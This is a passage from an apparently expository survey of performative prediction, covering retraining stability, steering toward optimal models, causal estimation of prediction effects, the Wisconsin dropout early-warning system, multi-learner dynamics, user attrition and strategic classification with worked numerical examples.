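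The biased coin behaves the same way if it has no natural lean (μ = 0) and ε is 0.75. A developer who starts at θ = 0.4 forecasts 90 per cent for people with X = 1, whose true chance is 80 per cent, and has a loss of 0.17. Retraining lowers θ to 0.3 and then to 0.225, and the loss rises to 0.205 and then to 0.225. With further retraining, the loss approaches 0.25, which is the loss from forecasting even odds for everyone. Each round corrects the model's overconfidence and so makes the coin harder to predict. A developer who kept θ at ½, and so forecast every outcome with certainty, would have a loss of 0.125.

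### When the performative risk is convex

A developer can find the optimum by moving steadily downhill if the performative risk is convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys in which the search could get stuck. A convex loss does not guarantee this, because the data change along with the parameters. Miller and colleagues added a condition called mixture dominance. For any fixed model θ₀, any two deployed models θ and θ′, and any α between 0 and 1, it requires that

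Risk(θ₀, D(αθ + (1−α)θ′)) ≤ α·Risk(θ₀, D(θ)) + (1−α)·Risk(θ₀, D(θ′)).

In words, a blend of two models must not produce data that are harder to predict than a blend of the two models' data. Together with the assumptions of the retraining theorem, this ensures that the performative risk has a curvature of at least

γ − 2εβ.

The performative risk is therefore convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining. For the coin, γ and β are both 2, and the curvature is exactly 2 − 4ε. The threshold can't be raised in general, because the example with the worst stable model satisfies mixture dominance, yet its risk stops being convex once ε exceeds γ/(2β).

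Some kinds of response keep the performative risk convex however strong they are. Suppose a forecast of a large winning margin keeps voters at home and shifts the actual margin by an amount linear in θ. The forecast error is then a linear function of θ plus terms that don't depend on θ. With squared loss, the performative risk is the average of the squared error over elections, which is always convex in θ.

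Convexity makes the optimum easier to find, but the stable model can still be far from it. In another of the paper's examples, outcomes have a fixed mean and a standard deviation of εθ, where θ is the forecast, so higher forecasts make outcomes more scattered. With a mean of 10, ε = 1 and half the squared error as the loss, the performative risk is convex. The stable forecast is 10 and has a loss of 50. The optimal forecast is 5, which is too low by 5 on average but halves the loss to 25 because outcomes are less scattered.

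### Lower loss and better outcomes

That forecaster gains by steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the distinction between learning and steering precise by comparing a candidate θ with the model φ now in use:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term, the learning term, is the candidate model's loss on current data, which ordinary learning minimises. The bracket, the steering term, is the change in that loss when deploying the candidate shifts the data. A developer steers by making this term negative. In the coin table, moving from the stable to the optimal model raises the learning term from 0.1875 to 0.1944, but the steering term of −0.0111 more than offsets this increase.

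Neither term measures whether the people concerned are better off. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that predict whether a patient will die. If doctors respond to a high predicted risk by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the prediction can cause the death. Suppose each patient in a group would have a 40 per cent chance of dying under full treatment. An accurate forecast of 40 per cent, with treatment continued, has a squared loss of 0.24. If a forecast of certain death instead leads doctors to withdraw treatment and every patient dies, that forecast has a loss of zero and is performatively optimal.

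Fybish and Susnjak contrast this with models that predict hospital readmission. A high predicted risk can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. The hospital wants that result, but the prediction then counts as a false alarm.

A developer can choose a loss that includes the harm and benefit to patients, and the methods below would work on that loss too. Miller and colleagues mention the need to weigh accuracy against a model's side effects, but they prove their theorems for a given loss. Converging to an optimum is therefore useful only if the loss measures something worth minimising.

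### Searching by deploying models

A developer with no model of how people respond can learn about the distribution map only by deploying models and observing the results. The slope of the performative risk has two parts. One is the average slope of the loss on current data, which retraining already uses. The other comes from the shift in the data, and the developer can't calculate it without knowing the map.

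The developer can estimate the total slope with finite differences. For a model with one parameter, this means deploying a slightly higher and a slightly lower value and comparing the losses. Around the coin's stable model, the performative risk is 0.18656 at θ = 0.26 and 0.18856 at θ = 0.24. Dividing the change in risk by the 0.02 change in θ gives a slope of −0.1, so a higher θ would do better, even though the slope on the stable model's own data is zero.

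The difference is tiny compared with the variation from case to case. The developer would need almost 100,000 cases under each value to bring the standard error down to half the difference. For a model with d parameters, the usual procedure tries random directions, and the number of samples needed to come within Δ of the lowest risk grows as d²/Δ². The method also relies on the risk being convex, and may otherwise settle in a local minimum.

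*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) presents a method that doesn't need convexity and makes better use of each deployment. It builds on the bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best slot machine while paying for every try and seeing only the payoff from the machine just played. A developer who deploys a model gets a whole dataset and can score every other model on it, and so can learn something about models that have never been deployed.

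Moving from a deployed model θ to a candidate θ′ changes the candidate's risk by at most L_z·ε times the distance between them. This gives a confidence bound on both sides:

Risk(θ′, D(θ)) − L_z·ε‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ PR(θ′) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) + L_z·ε‖θ − θ′‖.

If a candidate's lower limit is above some other model's upper limit, the developer can discard the candidate without deploying it. With the coin and exact data, deploying the stable model alone rules out every θ below 0.05 or above 0.45, which is three fifths of the range. A bandit method that used only the observed loss would have to allow for changes in the loss function as well as in the data, so its limits would be wider.

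The full algorithm works in phases, each of which halves the permitted error. In each phase, it covers the remaining candidates with a grid, deploys the grid points in random order, and discards candidates as the limits tighten. If the data respond only weakly to the deployed model, the grid can be coarse, because one deployment gives information about many candidates.

Regret is the total excess of performative risk over the optimum across all deployments. After T deployments, it is at most of the order

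√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (L_z·ε)^(d/(d+2)),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d is the zooming dimension, which is at most the number of parameters and is lower when few models are close to optimal. The excess risk of the final model shrinks like T^(−1/(d+2)). Halving it takes about 8 times as many deployments if d is 1, and about 4,096 times as many if d is 10.

The developer must also supply values for ε and L_z. If the supplied ε is too low, the algorithm may discard the best model. The models it tries during the search also affect real people. Regret measures the resulting harm to the developer, but it includes other harms only if the loss function does.

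### Fitting a model of the response

The number of trials falls sharply if the developer can assume a form for the response. Miller and colleagues studied location families, in which each data point is a base value plus a shift linear in the parameters:

z = z₀ + Mθ.

In their method, the developer first deploys randomly chosen models and estimates the matrix M by regression, then deploys θ = 0 to collect base values. The developer can then simulate the data for any θ by adding the estimated shift to the base values, and use the simulated data to search for the optimum. If the data have about as many dimensions as the model, the number of samples needed grows like d/Δ. For d = 10 and Δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, that means 1,000 samples instead of the million that finite differences would need.

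In the credit-scoring simulator, the two-stage method converged within a few thousand samples when ε was 0.0001, while a finite-difference method had not fully converged after a million. Both reached higher accuracy than the gradient methods that aim for a stable model. Miller and colleagues took this as evidence that stable models do worse than optimal ones. But with a response this weak, the distance bound implies that the stable and optimal models are close unless the weights are very large, so the gradient methods' lower accuracy is more likely due to slow convergence.

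At ε = 100, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy. The gradient methods hardly improved after 10,000 samples, and the researchers could not get the finite-difference method to work. However, the simulated applicants shift their features by exactly ε times the model's weights, which is the form of response the two-stage method assumes from the start.

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Izzo and colleagues (2021) instead treated the data as a mixture of bell curves whose centres move with the deployed model while their widths stay fixed. With a formula for the distribution, the developer can calculate the part of the slope that retraining leaves out.

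A form chosen for convenience will be somewhat wrong. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, bounded the excess risk when a developer fits such a form and then optimises as if it were true. The bound is the sum of a misspecification error, which remains however much data the developer collects, and a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√n with n samples. The bandit method has no misspecification error, but its sampling error shrinks much more slowly.

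Suppose using the wrong form adds 0.02 to the risk and d is 3. Leaving out constants, 10,000 samples give limits of 0.03 for the fitted form and 0.16 for the bandit method. The bandit method would need roughly 300 million samples to match the fitted form. If the wrong form added 0.2 instead, the bandit method would already have the lower limit at 10,000 samples. Lin and Zrnic concluded that even a wrong model can help considerably as long as it isn't too wrong, but a developer may have trouble telling in advance whether a model is too wrong to help.

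### When only outcomes respond

The problem is simpler if a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns and leaves the person's features alone. Loans and school support often fit this description, at least roughly. Researchers call it outcome performativity. The developer then needs to know one function,

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

which is the average outcome for people with features x if someone sets their prediction to ŷ. The "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to merely looking at people who happened to receive that prediction. Given this function, the developer can work out how any new model would perform before deploying it.

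Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, asked when past data are enough to learn M. They record each prediction and use it, along with the features, as an input to a second model that predicts the outcome. Without the recorded predictions, a change of model looks like an unexplained change in people's behavior. If outcomes rise by α for each unit of prediction, a model fitted from the features alone under the old predictions and tested under new ones has an extra squared loss of α² times the average squared difference between the two sets of predictions.

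Recording predictions doesn't help separate their effect from that of the features if the deployed model is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same prediction for the same features. Suppose a lender scores debt as x, from 0 to 1, and predicts a default risk of ŷ = 0.4x. The prediction affects defaults because a higher predicted risk leads to a higher interest rate, and the true average default rate is 0.3x + 0.5ŷ. In the lender's data, the default rate is therefore 0.5x. The same data would result if the prediction had no effect and the default rate depended only on debt, or if the default rate were 1.25ŷ and debt mattered only through the prediction.

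These explanations imply different default rates once the lender changes the model. If the lender halves every prediction to 0.2x, the true default rate falls to 0.4x. A lender who believed that predictions had no effect would expect 0.5x, and one who believed that predictions alone determined the default rate would expect 0.25x. The lender can't distinguish between these explanations by collecting more data under the old model, because debt and prediction always move together in that data.

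Randomising the predictions separates their effect from that of debt. Suppose the lender tosses a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 0.1 from each prediction. Applicants with the same debt then receive one of two predictions, 0.2 apart. The default rates of the two groups differ by 0.1, so the effect of the prediction is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors proved that, for people with given features, M can be learned in this way at every prediction the randomised model could have given them. Small random changes therefore support conclusions only about similar models.

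Randomisation means that applicants with identical records pay different interest rates, and the paper notes that regulation is currently an obstacle to this in lending. Some variation may already exist for other reasons. For example, a service that adds noise to its predictions to protect privacy also creates the variation needed to measure their effect.

The paper gives two alternatives for deterministic models. The first uses a deployed model that is more complicated than the direct link between features and outcomes, so that its extra complexity can show up in the outcomes. For instance, if debt directly affects default along a straight line but the predictions curve with debt, a matching curve in the default rate must come from the predictions. The developer has to assume that the direct link is straight, and the estimate will be wrong if it is curved too.

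The other alternative uses predictions that come in categories, such as "high risk" and "low risk". People just above and just below a cutoff are nearly alike but receive different labels, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff can be attributed to the label if nothing else jumps there. This comparison is called a regression discontinuity design. Applying the result to people far from the cutoff also requires assuming that the effects of the features and the label are additive.

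Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors tested all three approaches on census records of income, with simulated reactions to the predictions. Including the prediction as an input improved forecasts under a new model when one of the conditions held, but made them worse when none did. They recommend using such estimates for small, gradual changes to a model, since estimates for larger changes depend more heavily on the assumptions.

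A developer may not need to learn the whole causal function. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Kim and Perdomo (2023) showed how to use randomised data to learn a simpler predictor that is still enough to pick the optimal model for any loss in a chosen family. Both the family of losses and the class of models have to be simple enough. A school or a lender could then change how it weighs different errors without running a new experiment.

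### Dropout predictions in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023, was a test of this kind on real people. It used more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and school size, to estimate how likely pupils in grades five to eight were to graduate from high school on time. Schools received a label of low, moderate or high risk for each pupil, and the state recommended that they attend to high-risk pupils first. If the labels worked as intended, they would be self-negating, because pupils labeled high risk would get help that made them more likely to graduate on time.

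*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) analysed predictions made from 2013 onwards for about 215,000 eighth-graders, and the pupils' later graduation records. The system ranked pupils well. Nearly 97 per cent of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk and fewer than 70 per cent of the high-risk.

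The scores consistently understated the chance of graduating, and by different amounts for different groups. White pupils with a score of about 0.35 graduated about 80 per cent of the time, as did non-white pupils with a score of about 0.6. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore have helped white pupils before non-white pupils at equal risk.

Scores would turn out too pessimistic if schools successfully helped many of the pupils they were warned about, but also if the predictions were simply wrong. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers used the system's risk labels. The system put an error margin around each score, about 0.03 either way for most pupils, and compared both ends of that range with a threshold of 0.785. It labelled pupils with scores below roughly 0.755 high-risk and those with scores above roughly 0.815 low-risk. The researchers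 compared pupils within 0.01 of each cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

Labelling pupils high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised their graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Labelling them moderate-risk instead of low-risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both estimates are in the intended direction, and an effect of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the comparisons involved only 1,888 and 2,746 pupils, and the data are compatible with no effect. The estimates are also weak evidence about pupils far below the cutoffs, whom help might affect differently.

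Earlier randomised trials of similar systems were also inconclusive. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues cite one from 2014 that covered 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils. It found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no change in the other outcomes measured. A later trial in 41 schools had similar results.

Schools may have lacked the money or guidance to act on the labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for using the scores and did not systematically record how schools responded. Without those records, researchers can't tell whether schools did little or gave help that didn't work.

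Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also questioned whether the state needed individual predictions. Five schools accounted for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts, and within a school, individual features such as test scores were only weakly related to graduation. Adding these features to a model that already used school and district features improved its predictions only slightly. The researchers argued that targeting help by school and district would raise graduation rates at least as much as using individual predictions, and Perdomo told the technology news organisation The Markup (2023) that it would also be easier to act on.

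This argument depends on help working equally well for every pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. If some kinds of help work only for the few pupils at greatest risk within a school, individual scores could still be useful. The findings also depend on how segregated Wisconsin's school districts are. The researchers thought the findings might hold in similar states, such as Minnesota and Illinois, but advised against applying them to places like New York City without further study.

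## Populations with memory and several learners at once

The basic framework assumes that people react fully to each new model before the developer next collects data, and that no other model influences them. But a loan applicant may need years to repair a credit record and may apply to several banks at once. Memory can help or hinder retraining, depending on whether people replace their old responses or add to them. When several learners (developers or platforms) each train a model, the models can fail to stabilize even if each would stabilize on its own.

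### Slow and lasting responses

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next distribution from the current one and the deployed model:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

A stable point is now a pair, a distribution and a model, in which the distribution stays the same as long as the model is in use and the model is the best fit to that distribution.

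In one of their examples, a share λ of the population adjusts to the new model in each round and the rest carry on as before. Suppose the developer predicts the population's mean m with a single number θ, and people who adjust move to a mean of a + εθ. Then

m′ = (1 − λ)m + λ(a + εθ).

Retraining sets θ to m, so each round multiplies the distance between θ and its stable value, a/(1 − ε), by 1 − λ(1 − ε). Without memory, λ is 1 and this factor is ε. If ε is 0.5, the distance halves each round without memory but shrinks by only 5% when λ is 0.1. Reducing it to a thousandth of its initial size then takes 135 rounds instead of 10.

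If ε is −1.5, retraining diverges without memory, but with λ = 0.1 the factor is 0.75 and retraining converges. For example, if only a tenth of the overreacting drivers reconsider their route each round, the forecasts go from 12 to 10.2, 8.85 and 7.84, and approach 4.8 without overshooting. The drivers' habits have the same effect as smaller steps by the developer. They don't make a self-fulfilling loop with ε above 1 converge, because the factor stays above 1 whatever λ is.

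Slow responses also make experiments misleading. With λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, raising θ by 1 shifts the mean by 0.05 in the next round and by 0.5 in the long run. A developer who searches for the optimum by deploying each candidate for one round would see only a tenth of the population's long-run response, and would need to wait 22 rounds to see nine tenths of it.

Memory makes retraining less stable when old responses persist and new ones add to them. In a counterexample from Brown and colleagues, the next outcome is 1 + εy + εθ, where y is the current outcome. Retraining sets θ to y, so each round multiplies the distance between successive models by 2ε. At ε = 0.6 the models diverge, although the basic theorem's condition for squared loss is only that ε be below 1. Raising θ by 1 and keeping it there would add 0.6 to the outcome in the first round and another 0.36 in the second, for an eventual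 total of 1.5.

Brown and colleagues proved that retraining converges if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1,

where ε now limits the effect of both the current distribution and the model on the next distribution. The condition is equivalent to ε/(1 − ε) < γ/β. The left-hand side bounds how far the population eventually moves per unit of change in the model, so this is the basic theorem's limit applied to the long-run response.

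Using one ε for both effects makes the theorem too strict for populations that adjust slowly. With λ = 0.1, nine tenths of any difference between two populations carries over to the next round, so ε must be at least 0.9 and the condition fails. Limiting the two effects separately gives a better result. If at most a fraction c of a difference carries over and the model's immediate effect is at most s, the same kind of proof works whenever c + sβ/γ is below 1. For a population that adjusts gradually, this reduces to the basic limit on ε for any λ.

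People may also learn about a new model at different times. Brown and colleagues modelled groups that respond to the current model, the previous one, and so on. They adapted the credit-scoring simulator to three such groups and compared a bank that retrained every round with one that waited until all groups had caught up. Waiting took fewer retrainings at the two lowest values of ε tested, 1 and 25, but retraining every round always converged in less time. Over the first ten rounds at ε = 25, the best-informed group received 2.37 per cent more favourable predictions than the slowest group when the bank retrained every round, and 2.09 per cent more when it waited. Waiting made little difference to the slower groups, although the researchers had expected it to help them.

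These results assume a fixed transition map, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to check whether one exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* lets the data depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. A sequence of models is then stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced. A different model might still have led to better data if used from the start.

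### When a policy changes its environment

In reinforcement learning, a policy determines the action at each step, and each action brings a reward and leads to a new state. Standard theory assumes that the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states are fixed. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let both depend on the deployed policy. For instance, a self-driving car may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. The definitions of performative stability and optimality also apply to policies, with reward in place of loss.

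Stable and optimal policies can differ even with a single state. Suppose a policy chooses action A with probability θ and action B otherwise, where A's reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ and B's is 0.5 + 0.2θ. Choosing A a quarter of the time is optimal and gives an average reward of 0.525 per step. But B's reward is then 0.55 and A's only 0.45, so retraining switches entirely to B, which lowers B's reward to 0.5. The new policy is stable because A's reward is also 0.5.

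To make retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues added a penalty for visiting a few combinations of state and action much more often than the rest. Their theorem requires the strength of the penalty, κ, to satisfy

κ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2ε_r + 5S·ε_p)/(1 − g)⁴.

Here S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions, and g is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward now. With 10 states, g = 0.9 and both sensitivities only 0.001, κ has to exceed about 197,000. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so with such a large penalty, rewards would have almost no effect on the policy.

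In practice, a much smaller penalty can be enough. Mandal and colleagues simulated an agent steering across a grid while other agents could override its moves by giving up some reward. With κ = 1, retraining converged when the other agents responded smoothly to the agent's policy, but not when they responded sharply.

Learning from samples is harder because the developer sees only the states that the deployed policy visits. The proof for this case therefore assumes that each policy visits often enough the states and actions that matter for the next policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence results to linear Markov decision processes, a standard model of problems with too many states to list.

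*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that seeks the performatively optimal policy directly. In its simulation, with five states and four actions, each action's reward equals the probability that the policy chooses it. Retraining started from a policy that chose all four actions equally often and never left it, because every action had the same reward of ¼. Always choosing the same action would give a reward of 1 per step, excluding the simulation's bonus for randomness. The paper's method found better policies than retraining did.

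### Learners that share a population

Several mapping services may forecast the same traffic, and universities may receive applications that students wrote with other universities in mind. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies such cases by letting each learner's data depend on every learner's model. In a performatively stable equilibrium, no learner can do better on its current data by changing its model. In a Nash equilibrium, no learner can do better by changing its model while its rivals keep theirs, even after allowing for the effect on its own data. With one learner, the Nash equilibrium is the performative optimum.

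The biased coin shows how the stable and Nash equilibria differ. Suppose two forecasters share the influence that one had before, so that the coin's lean is 0.2 + 0.1θ₁ + 0.1θ₂. The stable equilibrium is still 0.25 for both, but the Nash equilibrium is 0.286, between the stable value and the single forecaster's optimum of 0.333. Each forecaster still gains from exaggerating, but controls only half of the effect. With ten forecasters sharing the same total influence, the Nash equilibrium falls to 0.256, because each has little influence on the coin alone.

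Having more learners can also stop retraining from converging. Suppose two platforms each refit their model to

a + 0.6 × (own model) + 0.5 × (rival's model).

If its rival kept its model fixed, each platform would converge, with its error multiplied by 0.6 each round. If both retrain, the gap between their models shrinks to a tenth of its size each round, but the distance between their average and the only stable point grows by a factor of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. With a = 1 and both models starting at 0, each takes the values 1, 2.1, 3.31 and 4.64 over the first four rounds and keeps growing.

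The models also keep rising if the platforms take turns retraining. If the rival stays at 0, the first platform settles at 2.5. The rival then settles at 5.625, and each later turn pushes the models higher. If the rival's influence were −0.5 instead, the average of the two models would settle, but the gap between them would grow, again by a factor of 1.1 each round.

Narang and colleagues proved that simultaneous retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium if

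√(Σᵢ (εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ)²) < 1,

where εᵢ is the sensitivity of learner i's data to all the models together. (This version applies when each learner's loss depends directly only on its own model.) For the two platforms, the left-hand side is about 1.10. The condition can be too strict, however. Two platforms that ignored each other and had an own effect of 0.8 would both converge, but the formula gives 1.13.

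Reaching a Nash equilibrium is harder and requires stronger assumptions. In one of the paper's methods, learners add random noise to their models to estimate how their data respond, and use the estimates to adjust their models. The theory also assumes that learners can see their rivals' models. This assumption is reasonable for public prices, but competing recommender platforms usually keep their models private.

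### From convergence to chaos

The models in the two-platform example can grow without limit, but if the learners restrict their models to a bounded range, the instability can take a different form. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) considered learners, such as hedge funds, that forecast the same price. The outcome moves against their forecasts, and each learner's influence on the outcome might reflect its capital. Every model is a set of non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the learners adjust the weights gradually. The stable and optimal models are the same in this setting, but the learners may not reach them.

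In the paper's simulation with two features, the weight p on one feature changes according to

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)·exp(α(p − 0.7))), with α = 20η(1 + L),

where η is the learning rate and L is the learners' total influence. The stable weight is 0.7. A weight above it makes the exponential larger than 1, which pushes p down, and a weight below it has the opposite effect. Close to 0.7, each round multiplies the distance by 1 − 0.21α, so the weight can settle only if α is below about 9.5.

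With η = 0.01 and L = 14, α is 3 and the weight p converges. Raising η to 0.05 raises α to 15. Starting from 0.2, p then takes the values 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472, and keeps jumping around. Piliouras and Yu found that p still behaved erratically when the learner estimated its updates from noisy samples.

For two features that aren't too strongly correlated, and any fixed learning rate shared by all learners, the system provably becomes chaotic once L is large enough. This holds even for a single learner with enough influence. Chaos here means that there are uncountably many starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close but never stay together. Those points could still be a negligible fraction of all starting points, so the evidence that ordinary runs can also be erratic comes from the simulations.

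Smaller learning rates prevent the problem if L stays fixed, but L grows as more funds enter. In the example, a learning rate of 0.05 works only while L is below about 8.5. Every fund may therefore have to lower its learning rate as new funds enter, and a fund whose rate has always been small enough can't tell from its own past results when it will need to.

### Users who leave or switch

People can also change a learner's data by leaving. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) examines services whose users leave more often when the model works badly for them. Minimising average loss favours large groups, so a small group may leave faster, which shrinks it further and reduces its weight in the next retraining.

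Suppose 60 users want a prediction of 0 and 40 want 1, but the service must give everyone the same number. It minimises average squared loss. In each round, the fraction of each group that leaves equals that group's loss. No new users arrive.

| Round | Majority users | Minority users | Prediction | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 0.40 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 50.4 | 25.6 | 0.34 | 0.223 |
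| 2 | 44.7 | 14.3 | 0.24 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 42.0 | 6.1 | 0.13 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 41.4 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.033 |

The average loss falls by 86 per cent, mainly because the people with the highest losses are gone. A developer who looked only at this number would think the service had greatly improved.

The 2018 paper proposes distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss for the least favourable mix of users within set limits, instead of the current mix. In the example, if the limits allow any mix, the service predicts 0.5 and both groups leave at the same rate. After four rounds it has 19 majority and 13 minority users. That is far more minority users than under ordinary retraining, but only 32 users in total instead of 43, so a company that only counted users would prefer ordinary retraining.

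The right remedy also depends on why people leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) compared four fairness rules in simulations. When people left because the model wrongly rejected them, an equal opportunity rule did better at keeping both groups represented. When they left because of their own perceived loss, none of the four rules worked. If the service also learned from its remaining users, the shrinking group supplied too little data, and predictions for that group became even worse.

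*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) treats the population as a mixture of fixed groups whose shares change with how accurate the predictions are for each group. It shows that this model is a special case of the transition map Brown and colleagues use for populations with memory.

If there is a second service, a badly served group can switch to it instead of leaving altogether. Suppose each user wants a prediction of either 0 or 1, two services predict 0.45 and 0.55, and users choose the closer one. Those who want 0 go to the first service, and those who want 1 go to the second. After one retraining, the services predict 0 and 1, and every user has zero loss. The small initial difference was enough to make the services specialise, without either company planning it.

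With squared loss, this process is the same as k-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters. Users switch only if it lowers their loss, and refitting never raises the total loss of a service's current users. The process therefore settles, but sometimes on a poor division. Suppose three equally large groups want 0, 0.6 and 1. If the first two share a service, it predicts 0.3, and the middle group stays because the other service predicts 1, which is further from 0.6. The total loss, counting each group once, is 0.18. If the middle group instead shared a service with the group that wants 1, that service would predict 0.8 and the total loss would be 0.08. Neither retraining nor individual switching leads from the first division to the second.

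## People who change their features to get a better decision

A distribution map can describe any reaction to a model, but it doesn't explain why people react. Strategic classification derives the map from people's interests. A firm publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants, and each applicant changes their features if the gain from acceptance exceeds the cost of the change. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books do well. If the school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that no one reads. The paper built on 2011 work by Brückner and Scheffer, who studied a similar game with linear rules and a cost equal to the squared size of the change.

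Let f(x) be 1 if the rule accepts features x and 0 if it rejects them, let g be the value of acceptance, and let c(x, x′) be the cost of changing x to x′. The applicant's best response is

Δ(x) = the x′ that maximises g·f(x′) − c(x, x′).

People the rule already accepts don't change their features. The others find the lowest-cost change that would get them accepted, and make it if its cost is less than g. The label y, which records whether someone is truly qualified, does not change. D(f) is therefore the distribution of (Δ(x), y), where (x, y) is drawn from the original population.

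If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the performative risk is the share of wrong decisions after everyone has responded. The firm's Stackelberg equilibrium rule minimizes this share, so it is the performatively optimal model.

How hard this rule is to find depends on the costs. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method for separable costs, such as the price of extra books, which have the form max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)). Let m be the lowest value of c₂ among the features that a rule accepts. Everyone with c₁(x) above m − g can reach that point at a cost below g, so even a complicated rule ends up accepting exactly these people. The firm therefore only has to choose m. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do this in a reasonable time on every large problem. *On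 the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction and cites this result.

### A lender with one threshold

Suppose a lender's applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those with an original score of 0.5 or more are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant. Raising a score costs 5 per unit, so nobody raises theirs by more than 0.2. Raising a score doesn't make an applicant more qualified.

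If the lender sets a threshold θ, everyone whose original score is between θ − 0.2 and θ raises it to exactly θ. The lender then accepts everyone who started above θ − 0.2, and the share of wrong decisions is |θ − 0.7|. The table gives costs averaged over the whole population.

| Threshold | Lowest original score accepted | Wrong decisions | Cost to unqualified people | Cost to qualified people |
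|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |

A lender that ignores gaming starts with a threshold of 0.5 and wrongly accepts a fifth of the population. In the new data, these people all have a score of exactly 0.5, so a slightly higher threshold seems to exclude them while rejecting almost no qualified people. But when the lender raises the threshold to 0.51, nearly all of them raise their scores to match. The lender keeps raising the threshold in small steps, and each step brings more qualified people into the cluster at the threshold. At 0.6, the cluster is half qualified and half unqualified. Rejecting it would cause as many errors as it prevented, so retraining no longer raises the threshold, and a tenth of the population is still wrongly accepted.

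Every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 is performatively stable. Retraining in small steps from 0.5 stops at 0.6, the first stable threshold it reaches and the least accurate of them. On the data collected at 0.6, a threshold of 0.7 would appear to double the error, from 0.1 to 0.2, because it would reject qualified people whose scores are below 0.7 in that data but who would raise them to meet the new threshold. A lender has to anticipate that response to see that 0.7 is optimal.

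The convergence theorem for retraining doesn't apply here. The map's sensitivity is only 0.4, but the loss jumps between 0 and 1, so it is neither smooth nor strongly convex.

### What the accurate rule costs qualified people

With a threshold of 0.7, the lender makes no mistakes, but qualified people with scores between 0.5 and 0.7 have to change their features, at a cost, to be accepted. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli et al., 2018) introduced a measure of this cost called social burden. It is the lowest cost at which each qualified person could get accepted, averaged over all qualified people. The burden is 0.2 at a threshold of 0.7, or 0.1 when averaged over the whole population, half of which is qualified. At a threshold of 0.6, the burden is 0.05.

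The average cost per applicant is 0.1 at every threshold in the table, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 shifts all of it from unqualified to qualified people, whom the lender would have accepted anyway. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes the same problem, in which people whom a firm could easily have identified as qualified must make an extra effort because others might game the rule.

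Whether 0.7 is the better rule depends on how much weight these costs get. If wrong decisions and qualified people's costs both have a weight of 1, the 0.7 rule gives the lowest total. If the costs have a weight of 2 instead, the 0.6 rule does. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) proposes adding a penalty to the training objective so the firm can control this trade-off.

The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose raising a score costs half the applicants 10 per unit, perhaps because they have less time or money, so they move at most 0.1. Every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 then gives the same overall error of 0.05, and a lender that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer one to another. But at 0.6 the errors are all unqualified people from the lower-cost group whom the lender accepts, while at 0.7 they are all qualified people from the higher-cost group whom it rejects.

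### Gaming and real improvement

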